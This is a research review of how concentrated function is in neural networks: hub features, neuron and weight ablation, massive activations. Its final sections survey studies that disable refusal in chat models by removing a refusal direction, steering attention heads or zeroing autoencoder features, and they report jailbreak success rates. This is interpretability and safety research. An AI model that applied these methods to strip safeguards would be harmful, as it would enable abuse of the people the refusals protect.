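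The ratios in Geneformer are all below 1, as a chain would produce. Across the eight sets of three features that Kendiukhov tested, only 7 of 5,000 measured effects were larger than the sum, so there was almost no sign of backups. A chain is also plausible because each set combined features from three different layers, and the earliest may act through the later ones.

The measurement method could also lower the ratios. A later feature's activation cannot fall below zero, so once one removal has switched it off, a second removal cannot reduce it. The eighth set, which mixed features from two pathways, had a ratio of 0.56, no higher than the others. This is expected if the overlap came partly from the measurement and not from the features' shared biology, but one set is not enough to confirm it.

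Either way, the effects of removing features one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing many together. If Geneformer's hubs overlap as these features do, deleting them together would do less damage than the sum of their individual effects.

### How stable the graphs are

A feature's degree depends partly on how much of the model the researcher examines. In the earlier paper, Kendiukhov traced 30 features from the same layer of Geneformer through all 12 later layers and found an average of 1,389 edges each, four times the average in the complete map. The average number of edges per later layer was nearly the same in both, at 116 and 114. Features in the first layer averaged 2,459 edges, while features with only two layers after them averaged 615. A ranking of hubs across the whole model would favor early layers simply because they have more features after them.

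The hubs also changed when Kendiukhov kept the model and test cells the same but used autoencoders trained on cells from many tissues instead of one cell line. With the original autoencoders, the top hubs involved the Golgi apparatus, RNA methylation and the response to growth factors. With the new ones, they involved histone modification, RNA processing and DNA damage. These experiments traced only 90 to 120 features, all with clear biological labels, so the choice of features may explain some of the difference. In the complete map, 8 of the top 20 hubs had no label, so a study limited to labeled features would have missed them.

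The way many autoencoders choose which features are active also causes instability. A TopK autoencoder, the type Kendiukhov used, gives every feature a score, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the model's state can lift a feature over the cutoff, making its activation jump from zero to about the cutoff.

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Li used five pairs of public TopK autoencoders, each pair covering one layer and the next. At each of 512 positions in ordinary text, Li set the active features in the earlier layer to zero one at a time and checked which features the next autoencoder selected. The selection changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. When it did, the features that entered or left the selection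 accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the total change, measured by squared activations. In a pair of autoencoders without a fixed number of active features, the features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 percent.

Standard attribution graphs miss these changes because they keep the set of selected features fixed. Li corrected for this by predicting every feature's new score and selecting again. In one pair of autoencoders for Pythia-70M, the correction cut the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

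The same correction made predictions of the model's output worse. Li tested how removing a feature affects the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The correction raised the average error from 0.146 to 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change. Much of the switching therefore seems to affect the autoencoder's description of the model but have little effect on what the model does. Kendiukhov's edge counts could have the same problem, since a feature may gain edges only because many later features were close to the cutoff.

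Li also trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M from different random seeds, which set the starting point of training, and tried to reconstruct one seed's graph from another's. Matching each feature to a single counterpart recovered 22 percent of the graph, again measured by squared size, while combining several features recovered 57 percent. For the features active in a given text, combinations drawn from the other autoencoder's whole dictionary recovered 85 percent, but combinations of only the features it had selected for that text recovered 47 percent. A hub in one autoencoder might therefore correspond to several ordinary features in another.

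Even when two features look alike, removing them may not have the same effect. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Li tested this in image models. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds, sampled 128 features from each, and paired every sampled feature with its closest match in each of the other four. That gave 2,560 pairs per setting. For each pair, Li removed the sampled feature and its match separately and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the sampled feature.

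The share that passed was 12, 41 and 70 percent in the three settings. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, and none of 4,608 passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the passes were not due to chance. Only 8 to 58 percent of the sampled features passed with their matches in all four other autoencoders. Nobody has shown that the rates are similar in language models.

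Hubs may be more stable than the average feature if they tend to be active often. *Position* (2025) reports that in Pythia-160M, features that are active more often have closer matches across independently trained autoencoders. However, that comparison sorted features by frequency, not by degree, so it doesn't test hubs directly.

### Degree distributions in language models

Nobody appears to have published a degree distribution for a language model's feature graph or attribution graph in 2025 or 2026, though some papers come close. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the mean and maximum degree centrality of attribution graphs, among many other properties, as inputs to a classifier. Those two numbers could reveal an unusually large hub but not the shape of the distribution. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language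 Models* (2025) builds a feature graph for Gemma 2 2B but first drops features that are active in many unrelated contexts, and those features may well include the hubs.

The closest measurement is of a network of tokens. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, made every token in a model's vocabulary a node and linked two tokens if their input vectors, the vectors the model starts from before any layer runs, point in similar enough directions. In six open-weight models, the share of tokens with k links fell roughly as 1/k^2.19, which resembles the distribution in a scale-free network.

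The hubs in this network are weak evidence of what the models learned. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones produced a similar tail, because data with thousands of dimensions tends to form hubs anyway. In each model, at least 99 of the 100 best-connected tokens contain no letter or digit. They are brackets, semicolons and quotation marks fused with line breaks.

The network is also an exception to the rule that a heavy-tailed degree distribution goes with a giant component. Its largest cluster held 2 to 13 percent of the tokens, compared with 17 to 55 percent for the random vectors at the same mean degree. The rule assumes random links, but 26 to 42 percent of the links here join versions of the same token that differ only in capitalization or spacing.

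Hu then tested whether Qwen3-8B depends on the edges by rotating each token's vector slightly away from its neighbors. This deleted 92 percent of the edges and cut the mean degree from 2.62 to 0.20, but the model still produced fluent text. Most of the edges had linked vectors whose similarity was just above Hu's cutoff, so a small rotation was enough to delete them. Each vector kept nearly the same direction, and the model could evidently still use it.

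## Removing parts at random and by rank: effects on general ability

Zheng and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the hub-removal experiment on language models. For each text, they built a correlation graph in which a hub is a neuron whose value tends to rise and fall with those of many others in the same layer.

The hubs hardly depend on the text. The researchers averaged the graphs of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B over a large set of web texts. Nearly 40 of the 50 neurons with the highest degree in the averaged graphs were also hubs on every individual text.

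They then set 1 percent of the neurons in the middle layer to zero at every token, in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. One percent is about nine neurons in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They tested each model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, removing the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20 percent, and removing the hubs lowered it by between 45.4 and 69.8 percent.

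The paper calls these figures accuracy drops, which could mean percentage points or shares of the original score. They are almost certainly shares. In a separate test, the 1.5B model still scored above 51 percent after an "11.73%" drop, so it must have started at roughly 58 or 63 percent, depending on the reading. Subtracting 57.5 points for the loss of its hubs would leave less than 6 percent, when guessing earns 25. Losing 57.5 percent of a score of 58 leaves almost exactly 25. The other models fit the same pattern:

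| Model | Loss after hub removal | Starting score if the model ended at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 45.4% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.5% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 83% |

These are plausible starting scores for models of these sizes, so hub removal probably reduced all five to guessing. The losses grow with model size, but this may not mean that larger models are more fragile, because a model with a higher starting score loses more points when it drops to 25 percent.

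Removing neurons from the bottom of the ranking did much less harm. The 1.5B model lost 2.86 percent of its accuracy when the researchers removed the 10 percent of neurons with the lowest degree, and 11.73 percent when they removed the lowest quarter. They also repeated the main experiment on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, by having it count objects in pictures. Removal by degree again did the most damage, followed by removal by activation.

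### Whether the hubs are outlier units

The hubs might largely be the neurons that produce massive activations, although Zheng and colleagues do not report checking this. It is plausible because, according to *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, these values occur in the same few neurons on every text, often at the first token, and one extreme value can dominate a correlation.

Suppose two neurons vary independently over a text of 512 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1, except that both have a value of 100 at the first token. Their correlation over the whole text is about 0.95, almost entirely because of that token. A third neuron that reaches only 20 at the first token has a correlation of about 0.65 with each of them. Massive activations are too rare to account for 40 hubs, but neurons with moderately high values at the first token could make up the rest. This would also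 explain why the hubs stay the same from text to text.

Ranking neurons by degree and ranking them by activation do not seem to select exactly the same neurons. If they did, removing the top neurons in either ranking would cause the same loss, but in the 14B model the loss from removing hubs was apparently 95.5 percent larger, which would put the loss from removal by activation at about 36 percent. Degree therefore seems to carry information that activation does not, though how much depends on how the researchers measured activation. If they averaged it over all tokens, an activation of 100 at the first of 512 tokens would add only about 0.2 to a neuron's average, and the ranking could miss that neuron.

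The experiment also lacks a mean-ablation control, which would show whether the Qwen models depend on the hubs' signals or only on their presence, as Llama-2-7B does with its massive activations.

### Damage from a few large values

A model can collapse without losing anything that resembles a hub. Llama-2-7B has at most four massive activations at a given layer. Zeroing them ruins the model, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that zeroing the same number of activations of about median size had no effect.

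The likely reason involves normalization. Before a block reads the running state, the model divides every entry by the state's overall size:

normalized entry = entry / √(mean of all squared entries)

If a state has 4,096 entries, one equal to 2,600 and the rest equal to 0.2, the normalization divisor is about 41, so an ordinary entry becomes 0.005. Setting the large entry to zero lowers the divisor to 0.2, and every ordinary entry becomes 1, about 200 times its former size. The next block then receives an input unlike anything it received in training. Zeroing an ordinary entry instead would barely change the divisor. Targeted removal therefore has a far larger effect than random removal, for reasons unrelated to the number of connections.

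*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) supports this account. It finds that models use outliers to rescale the rest of the state during normalization, and that removing the outliers without compensation harms performance. It also introduces a learned scaling factor before normalization, which lets the model rescale the state without large activations.

The large values also affect where a model attends. Sun and colleagues show that normalization turns a token with massive activations into a nearly constant vector. Such a token can become an attention sink, which draws a large share of attention although it carries little information. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, massive activations appear at the same layer as the sinks or an earlier one.

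Models depend on massive activations partly because of incidental design choices. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes two ways to avoid them. Models with explicit bias parameters in their attention blocks do not form massive activations, and changing how training updates those blocks suppresses them but leaves the attention sinks in place. By contrast, a network's hubs cannot be removed this way without changing its connections.

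Outliers can also have a more specific role. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer favor frequent tokens. Removing them greatly changed the models' predictions, while removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percent. Keeping only the outliers also caused a drastic loss, so the models need the other dimensions.

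Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that in some models, removing a single weight can raise perplexity by orders of magnitude. They called such weights super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment in five models and found the same collapse. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B lowered its score on a four-option science test from 80.3 to 25.6 percent. In OLMo-7B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but the science score fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. On this test, a model only has to rank four given answers, so its score can stay fairly high even when its writing is severely damaged.

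Subramanian and colleagues had no super weight coordinates from the original study for five other models, so they removed the two weights of greatest magnitude from each and found no measurable change. They conclude that super weights are not universal, but these models may have super weights that the ranking by magnitude missed. One of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, does collapse when a specific set of 11 neurons is removed.

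### Sets of neurons that fail together

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons, starting with those that changed most, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Across 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons. Three were enough in Qwen2.5-72B, where perplexity rose from about 10 to 22,400. The smaller Qwen2.5-32B needed 45, and its perplexity reached only about 100.

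Three models with 70 to 72 billion weights scored zero on all seven ability tests after the removal. Guessing would have earned about 25 percent on one of these tests, GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers.

The number of neurons removed is more informative than the percentage, because the paper counts neurons in an unusual way. Its figures imply about 226 million neurons in Llama-3-8B, some 180 times as many as Ji and colleagues count in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same layout. The tiny share that the paper emphasizes, three neurons out of more than a billion, depends on this way of counting.

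In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the collapse is sudden and comes only when all four neurons in the critical set are removed. The model's original perplexity is 17.9. Removing any one of the four raises perplexity to at most 18.5, and removing any three raises it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raises it to about 1.6 million. In log perplexity, the combined effect is about 126 times the sum of the four separate effects. The neurons behave like backups, any one of which can keep the model working. By contrast, the features that Kendiukhov removed from Geneformer had combined effects smaller than the sum of their separate effects, as links in a chain would.

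Removing hubs from a network can also cause sudden collapse, but the backup pattern suggests another explanation. Perhaps each of the four neurons can help maintain some large value that the model depends on, and the value disappears only when all four are removed. Qin and colleagues reject the idea that their neurons are outliers in scale, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since a neuron with an enormous activation would still have one at higher precision. Their ranking may favor such neurons, because it measures the absolute change in activation and large activations have more room to change.

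To test their ranking, they also removed up to 1,000 neurons from the three largest models at random, by activation, or by gradient. Perplexity rose only modestly in each case. The critical neurons stayed the same when the input text was in a different language, and also after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore seems to create these weak points, and later training leaves them in place.

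Other types of model have similar weak points, though of very different sizes. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports on two models that read images and text. Both first lost expressiveness and then collapsed, one after losing about five neurons and the other after losing about 1,200. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) examines models in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Removing certain experts made the model's answers degenerate, while removing random ones left it reasoning normally.

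Changes from fine-tuning may be less concentrated. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B with LoRA, a method that makes small, coordinated changes across whole weight matrices. They identified the 1,000 positions that changed most, then trained with those positions frozen. Accuracy was 62.77 percent, compared with 62.72 percent without the restriction. However, training could change other weights instead, so the experiment does not show the effect of removing those changes from a finished model.

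### A stable ranking can be wrong

The gap between targeted and random removal depends heavily on how researchers rank the parts. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience to find units that respond selectively to language in 18 models. Removing these units drastically reduced performance on language tasks, while removing random units did not. The gap was much smaller in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), which ranked units by their response to grammar. Replacing the top 1 percent of units with an average value lowered performance on grammar tests by 7.88 percent, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82 percent.

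Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared seven ways of ranking neurons in five models. A neuron here is one row of a weight matrix, which produces one output value. They zeroed the lowest-ranked neurons in one test and the highest-ranked in another, with no retraining. If a ranking is good, the first test should barely harm the model and the second should harm it badly.

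Three of the rankings use attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to the model's output by tracing that output back through the network. The others are random order, the size of a neuron's weights, its average activation, and Wanda, a score that multiplies weights by the size of their inputs. To test stability, the researchers also checked whether rankings based on 8 texts matched those based on 128. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30 percent of its neurons removed.

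| Ranking | Stability (1 = identical order) | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked | Perplexity without the highest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Integrated gradients (attribution) | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Relevance propagation (attribution) | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
| Both attribution methods combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

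The two most stable rankings were the worst at identifying which neurons could be removed safely. Wanda ranked neurons in almost the same order every time, yet removing those it ranked least important destroyed the model's general ability. Removing the highest-ranked neurons could not have revealed this problem, because removing the same share of neurons from the top destroyed that ability under every ranking.

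Eswar and colleagues score each ranking by subtracting the first perplexity from the second, which understates how much the rankings differ. By that measure, average activation scores more than half as much as integrated gradients. Dividing the second perplexity by the first is more informative. The second is about 7 times the first for average activation and about 14,000 times the first for integrated gradients.

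Nearly 40 neurons in Qwen2.5 are hubs on every text, but this stability does not show that the model needs them. The evidence for that comes from the removal experiments, where removing high-degree neurons did harm and removing low-degree neurons did little. However, Zheng and colleagues tested this in only one layer of two small models.

In the audit's larger models, removing 30 percent of neurons at random lowered average accuracy on eight tests to about 0.28, the level of guessing. A large scale-free network would still have a giant component after losing 90 percent of its nodes at random. Language models can apparently withstand the random loss of 1 percent of one layer, but at higher rates they lack the tolerance of random removal seen in hub networks.

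### Adding refusal by removing neurons

Eswar and colleagues then applied their test to refusal, trying to add the behavior instead of removing it. They looked for neurons that push a model toward complying with harmful requests more than with matched harmless ones, and zeroed them. Choosing neurons by attribution raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusal of requests about hate and crime to between 82 and 95 percent, and the model refused at most 8 percent of the matched harmless requests. Choosing them by average activation lowered refusal in every category.

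Attribution might have found the right layers without finding the right neurons. To test this, the researchers removed the same number of neurons from each layer but chose them at random. This layer-matched control is stricter than ordinary random removal, which spreads the damage over the whole model. Spreading the damage can greatly change its effect. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), deleting 103.5 million weights from one kind of matrix cut the average length of a small model's answers from 27.4 to 1.0, while deleting the same number at random did not shorten them.

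In all five categories of harm, the model refused more often when the neurons removed were chosen by attribution than when they were chosen at random and matched by layer. It refused 81 percent of hateful requests with the attributed neurons removed and 27 percent with random ones removed. For crime, the figures were 93 and 26 percent. The unedited model had refused about 49 percent of the hateful requests, so removing random neurons seems to have weakened refusal. A behavior with hub-like robustness should have withstood random removal.

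The 8 percent figure overstates how selective the added refusal was. On a harder test of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30 percent to between 57 and 88 percent. Adding refusal of medical and legal requests took so many removals that the model's score on a mathematics test fell to zero. The selection method and the automated judge both respond to typical refusal phrases, so some of the measured gain could be a change in wording. However, refusal also rose on a separate test with many other kinds of harmful requests.

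Removing neurons chosen by either of two attribution methods produced refusal, even though the two methods' top 1 percent of neurons overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent. Many different removals can therefore add refusal, but the refusal a model already has could still depend on a few parts.

### Training can concentrate importance

How concentrated a function looks can also depend on the training objective of the autoencoder used to study it. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several autoencoders on the states of an image model as it processed video. A simple classifier then used their features to identify the action in each clip. With a standard autoencoder, removing the ten features that mattered most to the classifier lowered its accuracy from 19.1 to 18.1 percent. Another autoencoder had an extra objective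 that rewarded keeping the same features active from one frame to the next. Removing its top ten features lowered accuracy from 20.2 to 10.9 percent, while removing ten random ones did not lower it.

The result shows that a behavior can seem to depend on a few features because of how researchers trained the autoencoder. It does not show that training made the image model itself more fragile, because only the autoencoder's description of that model changed between the two cases, and the damage was to the classifier. The measured effect is also probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the version of each autoencoder that was most sensitive to removal.

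The random control is weak as well. At any one place in a frame, only 64 of the 6,144 features are active, so ten random features usually include no active ones. Removing more of the top features did not always do more damage. Accuracy recovered to 16.1 percent when the researchers removed the top 100, probably because some features count for an action and others against it.

### Connectivity or scale

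The gap in general ability between targeted and random removal is large and appears in many models, but it is much less clear whether connections cause it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026), a study of simulated brain cells, used a control that the language-model studies lack. It compared removing the 7.5 percent of excitatory neurons with the most connections to removing the same number of neurons at random and, separately, the same number of connections at random. Hub removal impaired signaling more than either, so neither the number of neurons nor the number of connections lost could explain all the damage.

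A similar test for language models would compare hubs with other neurons that have equally large activations. Researchers would also need to repeat the removals using average values instead of zeros. If the damage disappeared, scale and normalization would be the better explanation. They already are the better explanation for the massive activations in Llama-2-7B, which can be held constant without hurting performance. They cannot be the whole explanation everywhere, because setting the 90 critical neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to average values still damaged the model. Nobody appears to have published either test for the hubs in Qwen2.5, so its drop to chance accuracy shows that the model depends on those neurons, but not that it depends on them because of their connections.

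## What refusal rests on

The best-known evidence that refusal depends on a small part of a model comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They found a direction that could switch refusal off or on in each of 13 open-weight chat models, which came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion weights.

### The refusal direction

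The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged its internal states over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average state on harmful instructions − average state on harmless instructions

Anything the two sets have in common cancels out, so r captures only how they differ. The researchers calculated many candidate directions in this way, then used separate instructions to choose the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least.

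Two experiments tested whether the direction r causes refusal. In the first, the researchers removed r from the models' states and gave the models 100 new harmful instructions. Refusals fell sharply and the models wrote harmful answers, so refusal depends on r. In the second, they added r while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused many of them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. So adding r is enough to produce a refusal.

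On a standard test of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction gave attack success rates of 75 to 79 percent in three Qwen models and 61 to 80 percent in three Llama-2 models. These runs used no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). With their default system prompts, the Qwen models gave similar results, but the rates for Llama-2 fell to between 4 and 23 percent, so some refusals can evidently survive without the direction. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, though further analysis by Arditi and colleagues suggests that its content does not fully explain the difference.

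Removing the direction hardly changed general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by between −0.7 and +1.5 points on a test of school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, on which scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers point out that this test includes questions on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

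Harmful and harmless instructions differ both in how dangerous they are and in whether the model refuses them, so a difference of averages does not show which of these the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues accept that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines where the refusal direction comes from and what drives it, mainly in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. After pretraining, the model already had a direction that weakly resembled the final refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.155 between them (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). By contrast, the model's representation of moral content was almost complete by then, and later training only rotated it by about 40 degrees. Later training therefore seems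 to build refusal largely from scratch, on top of knowledge the model already has.

Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the model's state between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single direction for harm affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of moral directions that included it, but the model's moral judgments changed more as the set widened. So refusal in OLMo-3 seems to respond to a narrow signal that a request is harmful and to depend little on other moral information in the model. This may not be true of other models, because refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to broad moral content.

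### Removing refusal features

Sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations more finely than a single direction does. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used one with about 16,000 features to study Gemma-2-9B-IT. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on ordinary factual questions, then set the top 250 to zero. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 100 to 55 percent. The model still refused every question about its own hidden instructions.

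Removing a different set of 250 features had the opposite effect. Refusal of questions about the model itself fell from 100 to 35 percent, while refusal of harmful requests stayed at 95 percent. Removing random features changed neither rate, and the model answered ordinary questions throughout.

The experiment used only 20 test prompts of each kind. The 55 percent is therefore 11 refusals out of 20, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent.

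The size of the effect also depends on how refusals were counted. The headline figures come from a program that searches for typical phrases. A language model that judged the same kind of output classified 70 percent of the answers to harmful requests after the removal as outright refusals and 5 percent as deflections, which means the model stopped declining on 5 of 20 prompts. For questions about the model itself, the judge counted only 2 of 20 prompts where it stopped declining. Most of the other changes were outright refusals that became vaguer deflections, so the second set of features may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

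The random control is also weaker than it looks. Only about 91 features are active at once, so 250 features drawn at random from the whole dictionary would usually include one or two active ones. Dokme and Vishwanath's control had the same weakness. Comparing the two targeted sets gives better evidence that the removal was specific. Both sets were the same size and contained features chosen for being active, yet each mainly affected its own kind of refusal.

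### Heads that lose the signal and heads that keep it

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) used jailbreaks to find which attention heads contribute to the decision to refuse. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary requests, on harmful requests that the models refused, and on jailbreaks that got the models to answer those same harmful requests. They measured how strongly each head pushed toward refusal.

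In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 heads examined responded differently to harmful and ordinary requests. During successful jailbreaks, 21 of these heads pushed less toward refusal, 80 responded about as they had to the plain harmful request, and 17 pushed more toward refusal. In Llama-2, 20 heads weakened and 62 did not. So in both models, most of the heads that respond to harm still do so when the model complies.

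To test whether the weakened heads matter, the researchers gave the models plain harmful requests and pushed the output of those heads away from refusal. Doing this to eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95 percent in Llama-3 and 82 percent in Llama-2. With the same intervention on about 20 random heads, the rate was only 4 percent in Llama-3 and 10 percent in Llama-2.

The result shows that a few heads can switch refusal off, but not that refusal depends on them. Pushing a head's output backward adds an opposing signal, which can have a larger effect than removing the head's normal contribution. Yin and colleagues report that the answers stayed coherent and on topic after the intervention, but they did not run standard tests of ability.

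The signal survives a jailbreak but is weaker. Average activation in the middle layers was 44 percent lower than on plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 28 percent lower in Llama-3. A detector that used this weaker signal in Llama-3, with no further training, still scored 0.888 at detecting harmful requests, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a model trained specifically for this task, scored 0.880. On Llama-2, the detector scored only 0.752.

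Two other studies found that jailbreaks weaken signals linked to refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a string of text that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests. The string reduced the strength of the refusal direction to roughly the level seen on harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This result comes from one string in one small model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) looked at several kinds of jailbreak in Llama-2. The eight attention heads with the most influence on safety had less influence under every kind, though different jailbreaks weakened different heads.

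### Many components write the signal

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can measure what each one contributes to the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues did this for every attention and MLP block before the point where they measured the direction. They edited a block by removing only the part of its output that lies along the refusal direction.

The researchers began by editing every component, which stopped most refusals. They then restored components step by step, each time choosing the one that made the least difference, until restoring any more would have brought back too many refusals. The components still edited at the end are enough to control refusal on their own.

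| Model | Share of components still edited | Share of the full effect kept | Attack success when only the other components are edited | Change in MMLU, all edited | Change in MMLU, smaller set edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −0.6 |
| Phi4-Mini | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% | −22.4 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-3.2-Small | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% | −0.7 | −0.3 |

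The full effect here is that of removing the direction once from the residual stream, so values can slightly exceed 100 percent. In Gemma and Phi, editing the other components did almost nothing. In Mistral and Qwen, it caused a fair number of harmful answers, so those components must carry some of the refusal signal too.

In the first round, restoring any single component made almost no difference. With all the others edited, one component apparently could not write a strong enough signal to bring refusal back. Deleting one component from an intact model is a different experiment, but the evidence from it also suggests that refusal does not depend on any single component. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B survived the removal of any single attention head and even of a whole attention layer.

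MLP blocks tend to push toward refusal on harmful and harmless requests alike, while attention blocks push much harder on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The attention blocks therefore supply most of the information about whether a request is harmful, and the MLP blocks add a fairly constant push toward refusal. In Qwen3-4B, however, some MLP blocks push against refusal.

The refusal direction in Siu and colleagues' study is spread across the entries of the model's state almost as evenly as a random direction would be. They kept the direction's largest entries until these made up 95 percent of its squared length, which took 51 to 54 percent of the entries. A direction with entries drawn at random from a bell curve would need about 55 percent. The result therefore does not support their conclusion that the refusal direction lines up with a small, privileged subset of entries. A single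 neuron inside an MLP block could still have a large effect on refusal, because its output can change thousands of entries at once.

As a control, the researchers randomly rotated the refusal direction and repeated the edit, which then had 0.6 to 11.2 percent of its original effect. Because a rotated direction is unrelated to refusal, this mainly shows that removing an arbitrary direction leaves refusal in place, though the researchers take it as further evidence that particular entries of the state are privileged.

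### One stage where the signal takes effect

Although many components write the signal, researchers can interrupt it at a single depth. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the model, so their experiment could not show this. Siu and colleagues, as their baseline, removed it from the residual stream only once. The attack success rate, calculated from their figures, was roughly 88 percent in Gemma2-2B and 94 percent in Qwen3-4B. If the components after that depth could detect harm and start a refusal independently, the models should have kept refusing. Those later components seem to rely on the signal that has already built up.

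Reblitz-Richardson proposes that the decision whether to refuse passes through a narrow channel just before the model begins its reply. At that position, the states of four models varied along the equivalent of 8 to 15 independent directions. In the three models with published figures for both positions, the count was above 33 inside the text of the request. The low count is suggestive but weak evidence about the refusal signal, because everything else the model is about to do passes through the same position. The measure also mostly reflects the directions that vary most, and OLMo-3's refusal direction is among those that vary least. The removal experiments are better evidence.

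One of the four models, GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson found that this reasoning could switch the model from complying to refusing, or the reverse. Such a model may not decide whether to refuse at a single stage, and most of the other evidence here comes from models that answer immediately.

### Why refusal looks like a bottleneck

Removing the hubs in the Qwen2.5 models, or the 90 critical neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ruined their general ability. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 70B, its MMLU score fell from 79.9 to 79.8.

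Removing the refusal direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests but leaves it able to do mathematics. The direction is therefore a specialized bottleneck, more like Anchorage's airport, which only certain journeys depend on, than a hub such as London. Many components write the refusal signal, and the rest of the model depends on it at one stage in order to refuse.

Phi4-Mini is the main exception. Removing the direction from all its upstream components lowered its score by 22 points on MMLU and 28 on a mathematics test. Editing only the smaller set of components, using only the largest entries of the direction, had nearly the same effect on refusal but lowered neither score by more than 2 points. Most of the loss in general ability apparently came from removing something that lies along the same direction but isn't needed for refusal.

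These experiments show that refusal has a bottleneck, but they do not measure how many connections that bottleneck has (its degree). As with any other direction in the residual stream, dozens of blocks can write to the refusal direction and every later block can read it, so counting these connections would not distinguish it from the others. No one has tested whether refusal features have unusually many edges in an ablation graph.

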